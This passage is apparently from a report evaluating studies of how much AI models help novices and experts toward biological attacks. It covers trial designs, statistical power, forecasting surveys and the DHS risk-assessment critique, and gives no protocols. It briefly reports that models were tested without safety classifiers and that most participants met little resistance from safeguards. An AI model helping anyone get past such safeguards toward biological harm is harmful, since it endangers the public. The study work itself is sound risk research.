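In one of the first experiments, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people with varying expertise write plans for biological attacks. Some used only the internet, while others also used one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only plans, scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced either one. The participants used the public versions of the models, which refused some requests. A knowledgeable model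 with strict safeguards could therefore have led to the same scores as a model that knew nothing useful.

OpenAI ran a similar trial the same year with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These gains weren't statistically significant either, but they are a reason not to assume that the least skilled people gain the most.

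More recently, Anthropic found a clearer effect in a trial with PhD-level biologists, reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model). Participants with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 on their plans, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable. Better models are a likely reason for the change since 2024, but the three trials also used different tasks and scoring systems.

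Planning trials provide evidence only about the early stages of the risk chain, where an attacker has to choose an approach and work out what it requires.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of practical skill so far. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

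Novices in this trial were adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines.

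Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. They knew the goal of each task but not the method, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

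The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

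The absolute difference is less uncertain. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. In Righetti's hypothetical trial, AI raised the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates by 10 points. The real trial is therefore evidence that mid-2025 models did not have an effect that large, at least for these people and tasks.

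### Why rare successes say little about uplift

The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Detecting that difference with 90% power would have required about 75 people per group. The tasks were much harder than they had expected.

They calculate that, with a 6.6% success rate in the internet group, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. An odds ratio of 3 would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 17%. An odds ratio of 2 would mean a rise to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed an effect of AI that nearly doubled the success rate.

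A common approximation shows how quickly the problem grows. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n \approx 8.6 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with AI. For the rates that Hong and colleagues planned for, this gives 72, close to their own figure. The table shows how many people a trial would need to detect a doubling:

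| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 43 |
| 10% | 20% | 210 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 350 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 |

A model of an entire attack might have a success rate as low as those in the last two rows of the table, where detecting a doubling would take thousands of novices, more than any laboratory could train and supervise. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer people, even when the baseline is low. By the same formula, a trial would need only about 90 people per group to detect the rise from 1% to 11% in Righetti's scenario.

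When few people succeed without AI, a given *ratio* between the groups' success rates is harder to detect, but a given *difference* is easier. Detecting a rise of 20 percentage points takes about 40 people per group if the success rate without AI is 1%, and about 100 if it is 40%. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. This works well if AI enables many people to succeed, but if AI only raises the success rate from 2% to 4%, the trial will almost certainly miss the increase.

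Their own pilot was too small to establish much. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, against one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the other group as three, although its account of the individual attempts implies two.

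The pilot is more useful for showing where participants had difficulty. Nearly everyone completed the first day's work, and everyone who reached the third day completed that day's work. Most of the failures, and most of the difference between the groups, came on the second day. Romero-Severson and colleagues think future trials should focus on how AI helps rather than on reaching statistical significance, and should let people attempt later segments even if they fail an earlier one. Experts helped pilot participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices can do alone.

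### What the smaller steps add

Active Site's trial contains more information than its nine complete successes. Individual tasks had higher success rates, and many people made progress without finishing.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance ($P = 0.059$). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference ($P = 0.025$). This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment, and because it is one of several comparisons the researchers made.

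Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the liquid-handling exercise into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. These results are not independent, because the same people are counted at each step. If a few extra people in one group get through the first step, that group will probably also be ahead at the next. In a statistical model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

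The researchers pooled all five tasks in another statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true figure is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It also extrapolates from only five tasks.

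The model that estimates an uplift of 1.42 gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applying 1.42 to each of three stages and multiplying would give about 2.9, so it would be wrong to calculate uplift across a risk chain this way. One likely reason the combined estimate is lower than 2.9 is that AI did not help people finish the DNA assembly. Another is that the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks.

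The raw results support the second explanation. Only people who had succeeded at growing cells could attempt to produce the virus, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about 2.2% of the internet group and 2.9% of the AI group would have managed both. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Success at the two stages was correlated, so multiplying the population averages for each stage gives too low an estimate of how many people complete both.

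### Wrong advice and weak questions

The participants' conversations with AI suggest why the benefit was modest. People could usually get clear step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They also needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials for the DNA assembly, but the models often did so incorrectly. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones about as often.

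AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which people traditionally learn by working beside someone experienced, and least with a task that depended heavily on information. Someone who expected AI to help more with knowledge than with manual skill would not have predicted this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

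Romero-Severson and colleagues saw a cruder version of the problem in their preliminary work. An earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not seem to make this mistake, but its answers were often so long that they slowed the volunteers down.

It is less clear how much better the participants could have done with more practice. All 153 had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but some in the AI group hardly used it, and 40% never uploaded a photograph to a model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

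Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells than those who used it less. But this analysis has a wide margin of error, and struggling participants may have asked the AI for more help. The trial measured the average effect of *offering* AI to novices. A determined attacker who had spent months learning to use it could gain more.

### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Ten participants without a science background worked through written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most did a single coding task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

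Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with AI, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two ratios would differ more with a higher baseline. If people without AI had been right half of the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

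Novices with AI outscored those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On one test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts with only the internet scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the novices' higher score with AI less impressive than it sounds. On this test and two others, a person had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get any credit. That rule makes low scores more likely and can exaggerate the relative uplift, although the AI group also did better when Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit.

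The one exception was a long virology problem, on which people scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of the gain on other tasks may have come from finding and selecting information, and someone who already has a good source would gain less. But part of the problem's instructions was missing, and the models refused some requests, so it's hard to be sure.

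AI models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that people did better when they deferred more to the models. That makes sense when the model is right more often than the user, but the DNA assembly in Active Site's trial shows the danger of deferring when the model is wrong.

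The study has weaknesses. Everyone knew whether they were using AI, some participants had experience evaluating language models, and the ten people who answered the written questions are a small sample, however many questions they answered. But the overall effect is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because participants may not have mentioned every obstacle, and developers may have been willing to let the models answer some of the test questions.

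### Why the results seem to conflict

AI more than tripled accuracy in one trial and had no detectable effect on the main outcome in another. The difference can't be due to model date, because participants in both trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The comparison groups were also similar. In both trials they could use the internet but not AI, and about 5% to 7% of their attempts succeeded.

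The tasks are a much better explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave people complete questions, usually written by experts, that had definite answers. In Active Site's laboratory, participants had to come up with the questions themselves, which meant realising what they didn't know and describing what they could see. They then had to judge the answers and carry them out correctly by hand. They could fail even with good advice, and the main outcome required success at three different tasks.

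A fairer comparison uses Active Site's estimate for a single task. Zhang and colleagues' interval, converted to a ratio of success rates, is about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence suggests that uplift is smaller in the laboratory than on a computer, but it does not suggest that laboratory uplift is zero.

The participants also differed in background, though both papers call them novices. Half of Active Site's participants studied a biological subject. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants could program, which probably helped them with the coding tasks. A threat model that assumes a "novice" should specify the novice's background.

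Model date matters when comparing these trials with older ones. RAND's participants had models from before 2024, and the Los Alamos pilot used o1, which was already an older model when the results came out. A null result with an early model is very weak evidence about a later one. Even a strong result can be hard to apply to later models, because a later model may answer the same question better without being any better at detecting that a novice has asked the wrong one.

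### When the comparison group also has AI

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam would help a novice more than Kimi K3. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. Reflection AI recruited 20 people with no background in science or technology and no education beyond undergraduate level. It gave Beam to ten of them and Kimi K3 to the other ten, with both models under false names. Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, using only the model they were given, and nobody carried out the plans.

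An expert graded the plans against a list of 14 requirements. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Reflection AI's trial had no group with only the internet, so it can't support the company's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. Kimi K3 would have given at least one person substantial help if an internet-only group had scored zero throughout, but both models would have been worse than the internet alone if that group had averaged 10. The trial does provide a little evidence about marginal risk, by suggesting that Beam helps novices no more than a model they can already download.

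Even that evidence is limited by the small number of participants. If one novice in 20 could get a dangerous amount of help from a model, a group of ten would include no such person 60% of the time. In a population of millions, the person who scored 56 may be more relevant than the 17 who scored zero.

Arranging a comparison group without AI takes some effort. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools at the network level, and Zhang and colleagues had to tell people how to avoid AI summaries in their search results. A trial with three groups, one using the internet alone, one using an existing AI model and one using a new model, could measure both total and marginal uplift. In a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti writes that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has recruited its participants.

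### From trial results to model parameters

Each trial tests a different assumption:

| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Result | What it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 36 people of mixed expertise | Internet | No significant difference | Success at planning |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees new to wet-lab work | Internet | 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without | Success at one laboratory procedure |
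| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Novices' success at the laboratory stages |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | About 17% with AI, 5% without | Knowledge, design and troubleshooting |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Another AI model | Median of zero in both groups | Marginal uplift in planning |

Active Site's result corresponds most closely to $L$ in Righetti's model, the share of people who would succeed in the laboratory. If AI multiplies $L$ by 1.42 for people without a PhD, has no effect on those with one and doesn't lead anyone new to try, the annual chance of a capable attempt rises from 0.87% to 0.98% on his central values. With a multiplier of 2.62, the top of the interval, it rises to 1.3%. In his full AI scenario, the chance is 6.9%.

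The trial could also raise estimates of the baseline. Righetti assumed that 1% of STEM graduates could succeed in the laboratory without AI, but 6.6% of Active Site's internet group completed the core sequence. Using 6.6% for STEM graduates would raise the baseline chance of a capable attempt to about 2.0%. The trial could therefore lower an analyst's estimate of AI's relative uplift while raising their estimate of the total risk.

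But 6.6% is probably too high for Righetti's $L$, which covers people who have to do the whole project themselves. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and used a virus that is easier to produce than many others. They also tested the tasks separately rather than as a single project.

Active Site also paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Righetti, by contrast, expects most would-be attackers to give up early. Because participants were paid to stay, the trial can measure the chance of success after 156 hours of work, but not how many people would do that much work unpaid. If AI helped mainly by keeping people from quitting when they got discouraged, the trial would miss much of its effect.

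Righetti says it isn't yet known whether trials like this one overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. People who learn to use AI better, or who have tools that other developers build around a model, could gain more than the participants did. But the participants used models without safety classifiers, and most users of commercial models don't have access to those.

### What no trial has tested

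No published laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps experts, or even people with some laboratory training. The trials with PhD-level biologists assessed only written plans. This gap is serious because even a small improvement in a strong actor's abilities could matter a great deal. Righetti expects laboratory trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

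No one has published a laboratory trial that used models from 2026. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were working. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using faster tests in between. Active Site plans to repeat its trial, and Reflection AI is in the early stages of its own laboratory trials.

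The laboratory trials tested general-purpose language models. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, two tasks on which their participants received some of the worst advice. No laboratory trial has given novices one of these systems, or an AI agent that can operate laboratory equipment. The trials have also tested only people working alone, so there is no laboratory evidence about how AI affects a team whose members can divide the work and check each other's mistakes.

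No ethical trial could measure willingness to attack, evasion of the police or deaths in an epidemic, so estimates of the change in risk would depend partly on judgement even if a trial measured skill precisely. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

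## Can estimates of such rare events be validated?

Analysts can check a risk estimate by comparing its inputs with evidence, seeing whether other experts independently reach a similar number, or waiting to find out whether the forecast comes true. The last check is usually the most convincing, but it hardly works for events this rare.

### Waiting for an epidemic

Righetti's central estimates put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.15% without AI and 1.0% in his AI scenario. The chance of a decade with no epidemic is about 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, give the lower rate a probability of only 52%. They would need about 350 such years to consider the lower rate 20 times as likely as the higher one.

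An epidemic next year would be more informative, raising the same person's probability for the higher rate from 50% to 87%. But the epidemic alone would not show that AI had contributed, and the evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

Scoring forecasters doesn't help much either. If the true annual chance is 1%, then in 99 years out of 100 someone who forecasts 0.15% will score better than someone who forecasts 1%.

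*Rare Events* (2009), a report to the Pentagon by the scientific advisory panel JASON, covers catastrophic terrorist attacks with little or no historical record. Aftergood (2009), in *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events*, quotes its conclusion that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon" and reports that the panel wanted to discourage attempts to predict such attacks. According to Inside Defense's *Known Unknowns*, JASON called it misguided to suspend the normal standards of scientific testing because the threat was urgent, as some people had proposed, and recommended social science methods over strictly quantitative models.

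JASON did allow that analysts might learn something about rare events by assuming that these events lie on a continuum with more frequent ones. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) does this by using the record of past attacks to estimate the chance of another one as large as those of September 11. Righetti's comparisons with assassination plots and heists are a looser version of the same idea. The assumption is harder to defend for deaths in an epidemic because a disease, unlike a bomb, spreads from person to person.

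The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) describes a workshop where one speaker, Orlitsky, raised a deeper objection. Orlitsky argued that nobody can calculate the probability of a one-off event such as a nuclear incident, and noted that two prominent thinkers could not agree on whether such a probability exists. On this view, the 0.15% estimate is a degree of belief, and readers can judge it only by the reasons behind it.

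These are good reasons not to treat 0.15% as a measured rate, but weaker reasons not to make an estimate at all, because anyone who decides about safeguards without an estimate still has to assume something about the risk.

### Comparing inputs with evidence

Some inputs are much easier to check than the final probability. Graduation records show how many people have a science degree, and laboratory trials show how many novices can complete certain tasks. Willingness to attack is much harder to check. Even a model with accurate inputs can give the wrong probability if it leaves out a correlation between them.

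In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed two threat models, one in which language models give attackers information and plans, and another in which specialised biological tools help attackers design something harmful. They argued that the evidence was too limited to support popular concerns and concluded that the AI systems of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

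They found only four studies of language models. One had no comparison group using the internet alone. The other three had such a group, but none showed a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" without giving enough detail to establish whether it was significant. The contractor Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four studies, so they were not fully independent of each other.

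There was even less evidence on biological tools. Peppin and colleagues cited research showing that AlphaFold learns patterns but captures little of the underlying physics or chemistry, and that its predicted structures are often less useful for drug design than experimentally determined ones. They took such limits as a sign that misuse of these tools was not yet a great danger.

Later trials, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, have found clear gains on written and computer-based tasks, which weakens part of their argument.

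But Peppin and colleagues also stressed that information is only an early part of the risk chain, and that no study had measured how gaining information affects the later stages. The Active Site trial, in which AI had no detectable effect on the main laboratory outcome, supports that caution. They recommended analysing the whole chain, paying more attention to models built for biology, and running realistic experiments with proper comparison groups, which is where researchers have made the most progress.

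### The GovAI reviewers

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review his model in March and April 2025. He looked for experts with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. He advised reviewers to spend about five hours on the task and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400.

The reviewers read a draft of his reasoning and gave a range for each parameter. They then used an interactive version of the model to see what their ranges implied. They could give final estimates that differed from that result, and revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's responses.

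| | Without AI | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Reviewers: chance of an epidemic per year | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Righetti: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers' figures, including the ends of the 90% intervals, are medians of their individual answers. They are close to Righetti's, but this is weak confirmation because the reviewers were not independent of him. They had seen his numbers before giving their own, and Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored them. They also worked with his six parameters, so they could easily overlook anything he had left out. The superforecasters had all taken part in an earlier survey that he used for some of his inputs.

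A standard formula shows how quickly shared influences reduce the value of extra opinions. If $n$ people's errors all have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With 11 reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 people. Even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth only two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero among people who have read the same draft.

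The reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Some gave 90% intervals for the same parameter that did not overlap, so at least one of those intervals must have been wrong. The median interval spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of actors, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

The review was still useful for catching mistakes and implausible inputs. Several reviewers departed from the model's output and questioned some of Righetti's assumptions. For example, he put the share of people without a science degree who would overcome real-world obstacles at 10% to 70%, while the median expert put it at 5.5% to 40%. The median superforecaster's estimate of how likely STEM graduates were to attempt an attack was about three times Righetti's.

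Groups without a shared model have disagreed much more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces results from the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 0.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, while the median domain expert gave 1.22%, nearly five times as high. For 2050, the figures were 1.5% and 8%. These were their final answers, given after they could debate the question.

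A stronger test of agreement would collect experts' estimates before they saw the model or talked to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has experts make individual estimates before discussing them, but uses only the revised estimates in its results. Publishing both rounds would show how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

Choosing the experts is also difficult. Anterola and colleagues want panels to include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as people who can interpret AI tests. They also recommend calibration training, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right, because panellists must reason about attacks that have never occurred. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warned that very few people understand both the subject and AI development.

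### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, none of whom worked from Righetti's model. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The Institute asked respondents to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change under 13 hypothetical findings about AI capabilities from tests in early 2026.

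| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The forecasters gave similar answers to the capability questions. The experts' median estimates imply that two safeguards together would remove about 90% of the extra risk: keeping models closed and protected against jailbreaks, and legally requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This estimate assumes the safeguards work as intended, but anyone can already download some capable models.

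Oddly, the median risk was higher if AI passed a virology test than if half of non-experts could actually make a virus. The gap may only reflect uncertainty in the medians, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from small differences between scenarios.

The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% also does not isolate the effect of the tested skill. Experts who learned that AI had passed the test by 2026 might also infer that AI was advancing faster than they had thought and that later systems would be more dangerous, and their estimates would include those inferences.

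The two figures can be consistent only if the tested capability seemed unlikely by early 2026. Let $q$ be the chance that it arrives by then, and $x$ the risk if it doesn't. Then

$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q)\,x$$

Because $x$ can't be negative, $q$ can be at most 20%. This rule doesn't have to hold for medians taken across different people, but it fits what the respondents expected, since most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030.

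They were wrong, because OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025, according to a comparison the Institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Taken literally, the survey implied that the experts should now put the risk at 1.5%. But when the Institute surveyed another group after August 2025, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The second group had different members and answered a slightly different question, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that people may not change their estimates by as much as they say they would.

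The Institute's chart shows 95% confidence intervals for the experts' *median* answers, and these intervals are much narrower than the range of opinion. The later group's estimates give a better idea of the disagreement, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

### Forecasting the Active Site trial

The later group, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, mainly predicted a result that would be known within months. Parry and colleagues asked them what share of novices in the Active Site trial would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

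| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, although the virologists knew the most about the work. Perhaps people who have done a procedure many times underestimate how hard it is for a beginner.

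The evidence for this ranking is not very strong. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order held more than 75% of the time, but none of the differences they tested between groups was significant at the 5% level. The ranking also depends on the measure, because the virologists came closer on relative uplift. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2.

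The trial's results are uncertain too. In the internet-only group, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval for the true success rate of about 2% to 15%. That includes the overall forecast of 12%. In the AI group, 4 of 77 succeeded, and the interval of about 1% to 13% excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. Chance could therefore explain the error in the overall forecast for novices without AI, but probably not the error for novices with it.

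Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the study's own counts, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although its summary says most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly. The estimates were also much closer together than before, but that may be due as much to respondents copying each other as to the trial results.

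Parry and colleagues also picked out the 15 people who made the most accurate forecasts about the trial. This group's median estimate of outbreak risk in the first survey was 0.18%, lower than the 0.3% for all participants, but the middle half of their answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Accuracy on a question with a known answer may identify better forecasters, but these 15 disagreed about outbreak risk almost as much as everyone else did.

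The respondents also estimated the outbreak risk given hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If only 5% of the AI group succeeded, their median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, it was 0.7%, roughly twice as high. If half of the AI group succeeded, it was 1.3%.

The doubling that forecasters expected is close to what Righetti's model implies for a fivefold gain in skill. On his central values, multiplying laboratory success by five for everyone without a PhD, and changing nothing else, makes capable attempts 2.2 times as common. The increase is less than fivefold because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk, and their contribution stays the same. If AI also doubled the share of people without PhDs who try, the figure would be 3.7. The forecasters' question also included laboratory accidents,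 which novices' skill should hardly affect, so they may have expected deliberate attacks alone to more than double.

Most respondents did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecasts for the AI group's success rate were 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The Institute's two surveys suggest caution about such forecasts, because respondents underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

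### Attackers who adapt

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into successive choices and events and gives each branch a probability. Experts supplied the probabilities, and computer models estimated the consequences for 28 biological agents.

DHS asked for an outside review, published as the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The review committee recommended against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. Its main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions like natural hazards. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can observe a defence and change plans, for example by choosing the least protected city. The committee therefore wanted DHS to calculate the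 probability of each choice from the attacker's goals and options instead of having experts supply it.

A model that treats attackers' choices as fixed can overstate the effect of a safeguard. Suppose that attackers can take route A, which succeeds 10% of the time, or route B, which succeeds 4% of the time, and that they all choose A. A new safeguard cuts success on route A to 1%. A model with fixed choices would show that the safeguard had prevented 90% of successful attacks. If attackers notice and switch to route B, it has prevented only 60%. An estimate of the effect of restricting one AI model could contain the same error if would-be attackers can use another.

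In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) used the September 11 attacks to illustrate the point. They argued that experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to that target and that weapon, multiplied them, and dismissed the risk as insignificant. This is a little unfair to event trees, because any one detailed scenario should have a small probability, and the total risk comes from adding up all of them. The method goes wrong when experts spread their probabilities over many options even though the attacker has good reason to choose one.

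DHS (2008) disputed the criticism in its reply to a draft of the review. It wrote that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' objectives and decisions when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's proposed models assumed an attacker who always knew which choice would do the most damage, when even the US government, after years of work on such models, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. DHS argued that a realistic model would have to use the consequences that attackers *expect*, and that nobody had that information.

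The committee's assumption of an all-knowing attacker is a worst case, but an expert's fixed probability can't show how an attacker would respond to a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. AI might make the committee's assumption more realistic over time if it helps attackers compare their options.

DHS added that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. This agreement is reassuring about the calculations, but it is weak evidence that either analysis was right, because the same department produced both.

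The committee had other complaints that also apply to AI uplift models. DHS had included repeat attacks, but the National Research Council thought every assumption would change after the first attack, so the original analysis would no longer apply. The disease models required data that did not exist for any of the agents, which Parnell and colleagues said gave an illusion of precision. DHS reported only relative risks, so readers couldn't tell whether the top-ranked risk was large or tiny. The committee also alleged numerous mathematical errors. DHS accepted one and said it had not affected the results.

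Righetti's model avoids several of these problems. It has only six parameters, and he publishes absolute probabilities. It also allows for some adaptation, since he assumes that better odds would persuade more people to try. But its attackers don't respond to defences, and he estimates their willingness to attack directly instead of deriving it from their goals. Deriving it would require a theory of why a very few people want to cause an epidemic, which may be harder to defend than his estimate.

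### Which assumptions matter most?

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. It can show which evidence would be most worth collecting, but not whether the model is right.

Changing one input at a time can be misleading when a model multiplies its inputs together, as the GovAI model does with skill and willingness to attack. Righetti warns that such interactions will be hard to measure and that ignoring them could lead to a large underestimate.

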